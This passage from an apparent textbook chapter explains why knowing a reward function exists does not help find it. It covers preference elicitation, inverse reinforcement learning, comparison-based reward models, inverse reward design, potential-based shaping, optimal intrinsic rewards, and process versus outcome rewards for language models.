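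Languages for specifying goals can't all be ranked from less to more expressive. Abel and Ho list average reward and temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward, but Subramani and colleagues proved that Markov reward can express some rankings that average reward can't, and some that temporal logic can't. Definitions of Markov reward also differ. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount of 1, which brings average reward within their account.

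A designer may still be able to train an agent directly on a goal marked "no" in the middle column. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained problems, and they sketch a more general method for any goal that is a smooth function of several expected returns. The agent estimates each return separately and adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the function fastest.

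## Why knowing that a reward exists does not help to find it

If a goal satisfies all five axioms, or the designer enlarges the state until it does, the Markov reward theorem guarantees that some reward function expresses the goal. The designer still has to find that function, and the theorem is little help in finding it.

### From an existence claim to a procedure

The reward hypothesis has the form "for every goal there is a reward function". A designer needs a procedure that starts from what the designer knows and ends with the right reward function. The argument that the hypothesis doesn't supply one runs as follows:

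1. If a goal satisfies the axioms, some Markov reward function expresses it.
2. The proof builds this function from the goal's complete preference relation, which ranks every lottery over histories.
3. No designer of a real task has the complete relation. A designer has a description in words, some examples, opinions about a few cases, and perhaps the ability to recognise a good result.
4. Many reward functions fit what the designer has, and some of them lead to very different behaviour.

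A designer may therefore know that the right reward function exists but have no way to identify it. Similarly, a chess player can know from a proof that every position has a best move without knowing which move to make.

The third premise is the most open to question. Nobody has written down a complete preference relation, but a designer might be able to produce any part of one on request, just as people can add two numbers they have never added before. A manageable number of well-chosen questions might then be enough to find the reward.

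### The questions a designer would have to answer

Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind in an appendix. Their fifth axiom fixes the utility of every long history once the utilities of very short ones are known, so the designer only has to judge the empty history, each single transition, and each transition repeated once. There are two kinds of question:

- Which of these two histories is better? The answers sort the list from worst to best.
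- What chance of the best history, with the worst as the alternative, is exactly as good as this history for certain? The algorithm finds the break-even chance by repeated comparisons that narrow the range.

The break-even chances give the utilities, and the reward $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone, as in the proof. Repeating $t$ gives $u(tt) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, so the discount is

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(tt)}{u(t)} - 1.$$

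If the can-collecting robot observes only its charge level, it has five combinations of observation and action, and the list contains eleven histories. Sorting the histories can take 26 comparisons, and finding each of the nine unknown break-even chances to within one percentage point takes about seven more. A patient designer could answer these roughly ninety questions in an afternoon.

The algorithm is efficient in the sense that the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of observation–action pairs. But a camera with just ten by ten black-and-white pixels can produce $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different images.

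The content of the questions is a more basic obstacle. If a robot arm adjusts its motors fifty times a second, a single transition is one set of sensor readings and one setting of the voltages. The designer has to say how good that fiftieth of a second is on its own. People who want a mug on the table have no opinion about this, because a movement's value depends on what it leads to.

Even when the outcomes are familiar, few people could give the odds. For a self-driving taxi whose outcomes range from a punctual trip to a fatal crash, a designer would have to say what risk of a fatal crash makes an otherwise punctual trip exactly as bad as arriving ten minutes late for certain. An answer of one in a million makes a fatal crash as bad as a million delays, and one in ten million makes it as bad as ten million. The choice between them affects how fast the taxi should drive. The answer must be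 precise because, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the algorithm would barely distinguish a late trip from a punctual one. Household tasks raise the same difficulty with lower stakes. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and others, who remark that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

The algorithm also assumes that the axioms hold without checking them. Suppose each of the first two vacuumings of a room is worth 1, but a third would ruin the carpet and bring the total down to 0. The algorithm uses only the designer's reports that $u(v) = 1$ and $u(vv) = 2$, so it returns a reward of 1 and a discount of $2/1 - 1 = 1$. The robot then earns 1 for every vacuuming and never stops. The discount formula is also undefined for any transition with a utility of 0, such as waiting, because it divides by that utility. The designer would have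 to answer a further question, such as how waiting and then vacuuming compares with vacuuming immediately.

### Algorithms that need the whole task in advance

Abel and colleagues use linear programs to find rewards. These programs don't require any odds, but the designer has to supply the entire environment, including every transition probability, and the entire task. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the designer has to list them, and each one specifies what to do in every state. As with the +1/−1 rewards, the designer must already have a solution, which the program translates into a reward.

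A ranking of trajectories is closer to what people know. One of Abel and colleagues' examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least to reach a subgoal in under twenty. This fits into one sentence, but it must be given to the program as a set of comparisons between trajectories. With four actions, there are about $10^{18}$ sequences of thirty actions. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the input, but here the input is enormous.

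Since some tasks need different rewards in different environments, Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Their partial remedy is an algorithm that takes a finite list of environments and finds one reward that works in all of them, if such a reward exists. This helps a designer who doesn't know which of ten buildings a robot will clean, but not if the robot is sent to a building that isn't on the list.

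### Inferring the reward from behaviour

A designer who can't describe a task may still be able to demonstrate it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* seeks a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. This heuristic selects a reward function, but the observed behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

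Suppose an observer knows everything about the can-collecting robot except the reward for a rescue, and sees the robot follow the cautious policy. Any rescue reward below about −0.76 makes that policy optimal, so the observer can't tell whether a rescue is as bad as losing one can or a thousand. This doesn't matter in the original office, because the same behaviour is optimal for all of these rewards. But suppose somebody fits a better battery, which runs flat in one low-charge search in ten instead of one in two. With a rescue reward of −3, the robot should now search when its battery is low, but with a reward of −10 it should still recharge, and the behaviour the observer saw in the original office is consistent with both.

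Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. For each kind of evidence, they asked which other reward functions would have produced the same evidence. If they would all serve the designer's purpose equally well, the ambiguity is harmless. They found that most kinds of evidence are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment the evidence came from.

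The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, an observer can learn at most the action's average reward from behaviour. In the original office, searching on a low battery gives 2 half the time and −3 the other half, an average of −0.5. Rewards of −11 for a search without a rescue and +10 for one with a rescue have the same average, so they lead to the same behaviour, even though they reward a rescue instead of penalising it. With the better battery, the true average rises to 1.5 and the false one falls to −8.9. For any number, some pair of rewards averages −0.5 with the old battery and that number with the new one. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. The result is weaker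 for rewards that depend only on the state and action, because these are the same whatever the outcome.

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. But people make mistakes, and a chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function is compatible with this policy, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. So even somebody who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

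Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and they show that some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. In another, the person wants exactly the actions they take, as in the +1/−1 construction. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation $(p, R)$ gives $(-p, -R)$, which has about the same length. In this explanation, the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always pursues it in exactly the wrong way.

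They also conjecture that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include many facts about human error. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversal result doesn't depend on this conjecture and is more damaging, since it means simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

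People still infer what others want all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared *normative assumptions* about which wants are plausible and which choices count as mistakes. Somebody has to supply these assumptions, because they cannot be learned from any amount of observed behaviour alone.

### What comparisons reveal

Asking people to compare outcomes removes some of this ambiguity. A designer who compares a search that ended in a rescue with one that didn't will quickly reveal that a rescue is bad. Developers of language models collect comparisons on a large scale. People see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and the developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_0$,

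$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, people split evenly. With a gap of 1, 73% choose the better answer, and with a gap of 3, 95% do. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula assumes that each answer has the same reward for everybody and in every pairing, and that how often people choose the worse answer depends only on the gap between the rewards.

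Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones if the errors follow the assumed formula. Perfect comparisons give only an order, whereas such errors also reveal the sizes of the gaps. Unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of every length determine the reward for every possible transition.

The variety of lengths matters because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, pairwise choices identify only differences in reward. An unknown constant added to the reward is harmless when a chatbot gives single answers. But suppose people compare equally long clips of an agent in a maze. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes none of the comparisons, yet it can make the agent stay in the maze for ever, as in the earlier example.

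How often people prefer an answer can also be a poor measure of how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everybody prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as about equally large. A developer choosing between two models needs to know how much each improvement matters. In one example, the first model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, and the second is better by 100 on a third prompt, where it avoids a medical error. Counting wins favours the first model, even though the second is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that learns only which answer is better can always pick the model the developer would prefer.

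They then asked five labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected over 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain information that the choices don't, though the result isn't surprising, since the test was itself in money. Willingness to pay resembles the break-even odds in Bowling and colleagues' algorithm. A question about payment is easier to answer than one about odds, and the labellers took only 6–10% longer, but the designer still has to trust the numbers people give.

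A close vote is also ambiguous, because two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this ambiguity can make a fitted reward rank answers in the wrong order even when every majority is right. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B's advantage over C is easy to see, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time. If one score per answer explained the choices between A and B and between B and C, A would beat C about 92% of the time. No scores fit all three percentages, and the best compromise is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Collecting more votes would not fix this, because it would only measure the same percentages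 more precisely.

Xing found inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and they were larger than chance would explain. Xing also proved a counterpart to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, showing that any reward function fits any set of percentages if attention and bias can vary freely from pair to pair.

Disagreement between people causes a further loss of information. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone's ranking were random. Asking people for their favourite of the three would distinguish the two cases, because B is nobody's favourite in the first and a third of people's favourite in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of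 preferences in a group, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

Filling other gaps in the data requires different questions. Comparisons can't identify both an answer's average reward and how much judgements of it vary, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that asking whether each answer passes two fixed thresholds is enough to identify both. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only if the comparisons connect them. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data don't show whether a given poem is better than a given recipe. Each of these remedies involves asking people for information that simple choices leave out, so the designer has to know what is missing before collecting the data. Even a reward model that fits its data well can fail once an agent optimises hard against it.

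### Two rewards that agree until the terrain changes

Designers often write a reward function anyway, knowing that it is only approximate. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true reward function is too complex to write down exactly. An approximate reward is still evidence about the true objective, especially if the agent knows which situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a robot has to cross a landscape to reach a target. Its designer has a map with only dirt and grass, and writes a reward of −1 for each cell of dirt and −3 for each cell of grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, so its reward is 0. The true objective is the same except that lava has a reward of −100.

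| Map | Route | Written reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | six dirt | −6 | −6 |
| training | two dirt, two grass | −8 | −8 |
| new | six dirt | −6 | −6 |
| new | two dirt, two lava | −2 | −202 |

The two functions agree on every possible route in the training map, so no test there could reveal the mistake. On the new map, a robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava.

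Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as an observation to explain. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If $r^*$ is the true objective, $\tilde r$ the written reward and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

$$\Pr(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\,]\big),$$

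where $\xi$ is the route that a robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot starts with a prior over true objectives and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the designer could have written either −3 or −0.5 for grass. Writing −3 sends the robot over the dirt, and writing −0.5 sends it over the grass. If the true value of grass is −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8, so the designer writes −3 with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8}) = 0.88$. If the true value is −0.5, the dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass route is worth −3, and the probability of writing −3 is only 0.05. A robot that initially considers both true values equally likely therefore assigns a probability of 95% to −3 after seeing the designer write it.

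The written reward, however, contains no information about lava, because no route in the training map crosses any. True values of −100, 0 and +100 for lava all make the written reward equally likely, so if the robot considered them equally likely beforehand, it still does.

A robot that maximised the expected reward would still drive through the lava, because the average of the three values is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. The lava route could give a reward as low as −202, so the robot takes the dirt route, which gives −6.

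In tests on randomly generated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward exactly. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only fifty raw measurements for each cell. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the written reward applied to those labels. The labels aren't a linear function of the measurements, which made it harder for the robot to find a reward that matched the training behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

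The worst-case rule makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this would include a pot of gold. The method requires that the robot know which environment the designer had in mind and that the true objective be among the candidates. The candidates were weighted sums of a cell's features, and if those features were just colour values, probably no weighted sum would come close to the true objective. The method also assumes that designers make independent random errors, but real designers may repeat the same mistake.

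*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot then infers a single objective from all of these rewards. This makes the designer's work easier, but the robot still learns nothing about terrain that is missing from every training environment.

Inverse reward design can therefore find places where a written reward is unreliable, but it can't supply the missing values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. This would improve on Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, because a designer can easily answer one question about lava but not $10^{30}$ questions about single transitions.

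### What the hypothesis is still good for

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that it was never meant as a design method. Sutton's sentence is about how we can think of goals, and Bowling and colleagues set out to establish when it is true, with an algorithm for constructing a reward as an extra. This reply is fair, because a reward can exist even if it is hard to find. But it also means that the hypothesis is not a reason to trust a particular reward function.

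The theory still has practical uses. If Abel and colleagues' linear program finds no reward for a task, the designer knows that adjusting the numbers further is pointless. In the lamp example, no choice of rewards would have worked, but recording the last colour in the state solved the problem. A designer can also check a goal against the axioms to learn whether it needs more memory, a variable discount or something other than a scalar reward.

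The theorem also shows that reward learning is ambiguous because the learner has only partial information about the designer's preferences. A complete preference relation that satisfies the axioms determines the reward function up to a change of unit. If two candidates differ by more than that, they rank some pair of lotteries differently, and the designer's opinion of that pair would rule out at least one of them. For the robot on the new map, it would be enough to ask the designer whether crossing two cells of lava is better than crossing four more cells of dirt. The theorem guarantees that such a question exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think to ask it before the robot encounters lava.

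## Reward that states the goal and reward that teaches it

A reward function can describe a goal correctly and still be useless for learning. In 2016, Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola tried to teach a simulated glider to soar, which means circling in columns of rising air to gain height without an engine. Each flight lasted two and a half minutes, and the agent could adjust the tilt of the wings once a second. The goal was to gain altitude, so the researchers first gave a reward at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. With this reward, the agent failed to learn in flights of realistic length. It learned best when it received a reward every second that combined the surrounding air's vertical speed and vertical acceleration. After a few hundred flights, it was spiralling upwards and hardly ever touched the ground.

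A reward function defines the task by ranking policies, and it provides the feedback from which an agent improves. The reward hypothesis concerns only the ranking. The standard set by Bowling and colleagues, for example, doesn't cover how quickly an agent could learn from a reward. The altitude reward defined the task well but provided poor feedback. A flight involves 150 decisions, and a single number at the end gives little indication of which ones helped. The study's discount factor of 0.98 also reduces that number to about 5% of its size when it is counted from the start of the flight.

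Sutton and Barto want the reward to convey what to achieve, not how, and warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. The glider's wind reward is less of an exception to this advice than it seems. Nobody wanted wind for its own sake, but rewarding it comes close to rewarding altitude. A glider climbs at the speed of the rising air minus its own sink rate, so the air speeds over a flight add up to the altitude gained plus the distance the glider sank through the air. The accelerations add up to the air's final speed minus its initial speed, which is small over a whole flight. Discounting aside, the wind reward therefore ranks flights much as the altitude reward does, except where a style of flying changes how fast the glider sinks. The main difference is that the wind reward gives feedback every second.

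A designer can also base the reward on information that the agent will never have. *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions* (2024) sets the reward at each second to the climb rate minus a fiftieth of the distance in metres from the centre of the rising column of air, so being 50 metres off centre cancels a climb of one metre per second. The agent can't observe the centre, and it would be very hard to measure in real flight, but a simulator can supply it during training.

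### When reward hardly ever arrives

A reward is *sparse* if it is the same, usually zero, at almost every step. Suppose a robot has to make ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and receives a reward only after the tenth. A robot that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, every attempt has the same return, so the robot has no basis for preferring one to another. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this the plateau problem in 1961.

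How sparse a reward is depends on the agent as well as the task. If the robot already chose the correct move nine times out of ten, it would succeed in 35% of its attempts and so receive the reward often. One remedy is therefore a better starting policy. Another is to reward easy approximations at first and demand more as the learner improves. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals this way and called it shaping. In reinforcement learning, *reward shaping* now usually means adding rewards that guide the agent towards the goal and keeping them throughout training.

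### A bonus for progress

Suppose the office robot is in a corridor, three steps from its charger. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the charger gives a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 4 for every step towards the charger, but no penalty for stepping away.

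| Behaviour | Original return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| go straight to the charger | 8.1 | 18.94 |
| step forward, step back, then go straight there | 6.56 | 19.34 |
| walk up to the charger, then step back and forth for ever | 0 | 22.95 |

The bonus reverses the order. When the robot is next to the charger, entering it gives $4 + 10 = 14$ and ends all further reward. Turning back gives nothing at first but then a bonus on every second step, worth 18.95 in total, so looping forever is the robot's best policy. Any bonus above about 2.7 has this effect. A smaller one would have been safe, but a designer can calculate the limit only by working out the best policy under each bonus.

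Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and decides to value beating the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best plan is to improve and relapse repeatedly.

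### Charging for the way back

The solution is to deduct the extra reward the agent earned for moving toward the goal when it moves back. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to the goal. If rewards are not discounted, the extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Any route that returns to its starting point then earns no extra reward in total, because the rises and falls in potential cancel.

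Discounting upsets this balance, because a charge that comes a step later weighs less than the bonus before it. Multiplying the new state's potential by the discount factor restores it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is the form that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed in 1999. To see how it works, add up the discounted extra rewards over $n$ steps:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(S_1) - \Phi(S_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(S_2) - \Phi(S_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^n\Phi(S_n) - \Phi(S_0).$$

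The potentials in between cancel, as the utilities did when Bowling and colleagues turned them into rewards. If the task goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. All that remains is $-\Phi(S_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. So for every policy $\pi$,

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s),$$

where $V'$ is the value with the extra rewards and $V$ the value without them. Every policy's value from a given state shifts by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and the order of all the others survives too, which was not the case with the +1/−1 rewards.

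In the corridor, let the potential be 0 at the start, 4 after one step, 8 next to the charger and 0 at the charger itself. The two steps that bring the robot next to the charger now give rewards of 3.6 and 3.2, and stepping back from there gives $-4.4$. Arriving at the charger adds $-8$ to the original reward of 10, leaving 2. The extra rewards along the direct route add up to $3.6 + 0.9 \times 3.2 - 0.81 \times 8 = 0$, so its return is 8.1 again. The return from endless pacing is also back to its original value of 0.

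The potential should be zero wherever a task can end, even though this subtracts reward when the robot reaches the charger. Suppose there is a staircase beside the charger, and falling down it also ends the task, with an original reward of 0. If the designer gave the foot of the stairs a potential of 12, a robot that fell on its third step would keep $0.9^3 \times 12 = 8.75$, more than the 8.1 for reaching the charger.

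Other kinds of bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, as a bonus of 2 was in the corridor. But Abel and Ho point out that without the potential-based form, there is no general guarantee that the best behaviour will stay the same. A designer who doesn't know the environment well therefore has good reason to use this form.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers any potential, even an absurd one, so it doesn't imply that learning gets faster. The ideal potential for a state is its value under the best policy. In the corridor these values are 8.1, 9 and 10. With them as potentials, every correct move has a total reward of 0 and every step back has a negative one, so a robot that considered only the next reward would act perfectly. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer guesses. In an example from Klassen's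 slides, an agent crossing a grid receives a reward of -1 per step and moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. The designer expects about 0.8 cells of progress per step, and so sets the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8.

Such a guess can mislead the agent. If the only route to a building's exit first leads away from it, a potential based on distance draws the agent to the wall nearest the exit. The agent will eventually learn to go around, but perhaps later than it would have without the potential.

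Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as raising a learner's initial estimates by the potential. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, Q-learning, one of the best known, moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The error is the gap between that target and the current estimate. Suppose one robot receives potential-based rewards and its estimates all start at 0, while a second robot doesn't receive them but its estimates for each state $s$ start at $\Phi(s)$. Both take the step that brings them next to the charger. The first robot's error is the extra reward, $0.9 \times 8 - 4 = 3.2$. The second receives no reward, but its estimates for the two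 states start at 4 and 8, so its error is also $0.9 \times 8 - 4 = 3.2$.

Both learners therefore make the same correction. By repeating this argument, Wiewiora proved that they do so after every step if they have the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike.

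The designer can therefore follow Sutton and Barto's advice and still help the agent, by using the reward to describe only the goal and putting hints in the initial values, where experience will correct them. Sutton and Barto recommend this, though they add that it doesn't always speed up learning. Wiewiora considers it simpler than shaping when the states can be listed, but thinks shaping may still have advantages when states vary continuously.

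The equivalence also explains why a potential can do harm. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent has to find a goal in a deterministic environment. If the agent's initial estimates are too high, it tries everything and finds the goal in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. If they are too low, the time can grow exponentially. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

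Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it doesn't determine which policy the agent will have reached when training stops. If training ends too early, or the agent can't represent the best policy, it may end up with a poor one even though a better one still ranks higher.

### The best reward for a limited agent

For agents like these, it may be better to change the ranking. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fitness function $F$, which scores an agent's whole life $h$ by what the designer wants. They then ask which reward function, given to a particular agent $A$, leads to the highest average fitness over a range of environments:

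$$r_A^{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid A \text{ learns from } r\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, including one that rewards fitness directly. The best candidate can't do worse than that one, and whether it does better depends on $A$. An agent with unlimited time, memory and computing power would gain nothing from a different reward. Jonathan Sorg, one of the paper's four authors, called his 2011 thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that an agent with limited reasoning ability may do badly at a task if it optimises the task's own reward, and that another reward may enable it to learn the task.

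In their first experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and an open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime. The agent uses Q-learning and has to discover where the boxes are. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The table compares the best of these with the best reward that depended on eating alone, for lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

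| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

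The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, which has no fitness value in itself, and gives more reward for a meal when both boxes are open. It led to more meals than the best function that rewards only eating. When rewarded only for eating, the agent mostly loitered by one box and waited for it to close. With the best reward function, it ran back and forth between the two boxes, which is usually more efficient because the walk takes fewer steps than the ten a box takes on average to close. Some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but the agents neglected to eat.

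The small penalty for hunger in the right-hand column also matters. Changing it to 0 made the agent do much worse, even though adding a constant to every reward in a never-ending task doesn't change the task. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the agent's initial estimates, which were close to zero. When most rewards are slightly negative, these estimates are optimistic, so the agent tries actions it hasn't taken yet.

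In another version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. During that time, a reward for eating gave the agent no reason to go near the boxes. The best reward again favoured opening boxes, so the agent had learned the route by the time the food appeared.

The second experiment used a different kind of limitation. A bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors, and there is a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when it is in the same cell, and it doesn't remember where it has looked. It learns a model of the world on the false assumption that its current observation is all that matters, and then plans perfectly within that model. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

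$$r = \beta_F \cdot [\text{just eaten}] + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term rewards it for doing something it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| none, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
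| best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Averaged over 200 runs, a bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one with no reward at all. Its model predicted worms where it had found them before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, so the bird moved systematically from corridor to corridor.

Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped this bird, because it already planned perfectly within its faulty model, and a potential doesn't change which plan is best in any model. A better memory might have made the bonus unnecessary, since a bird that knew which corridors it had checked since its last meal could infer where to look next. Novelty is only one of many possible teaching rewards. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* describes a form of artificial curiosity that rewards an agent when its predictions improve, an idea the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber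 introduced in the early 1990s. Rewarding correct predictions instead would be a mistake, because an agent could earn that reward by staring at a blank wall.

People's taste for certain foods is a natural example of a reward that differs from the goal it serves. Animals can't measure the nutritional value of most foods, and nobody lives long enough to find a healthy diet safely by trial and error. Evolution instead made certain tastes rewarding because they went with good nutrition where our ancestors lived. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants. A creature without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex. How well these rewards work depends on the environment, though, and a liking for sugar serves people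 less well now that sugar is easy to get.

Singh and colleagues still think that Sutton and Barto's advice is sound for a designer who relies on intuition. Their own rewards came from an extensive search, which needed a fitness function to score each candidate. Anyone who uses this method must already be able to measure the true objective, so it solves the problem of teaching a goal but not the problem of stating one. The best reward also depends on the agent. Under the bird's best reward, a worm adds only 0.147, while a step that repeats nothing recent can earn almost 0.989. A more capable bird might well seek variety and eat worms only when they were on its way.

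### Credit for each step in language models

Developers who train language models to reason face the same choice. The simplest reward, an *outcome reward*, is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, however long the solution. A *process reward* also gives credit for intermediate steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are simple and easy to scale where a program can check the answer, but they don't indicate which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they are expensive to obtain and may give credit for steps that only look plausible.

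*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward on one competition problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factorises into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines, with 67 points on one and 51 on the other. Both lines include the origin, so there are 117 solutions in total. For the process reward, a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results. The researchers also made two altered versions of the model, one trained towards the correct answer and one trained away from it.

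| Starting model | Correct before | After outcome reward | After process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
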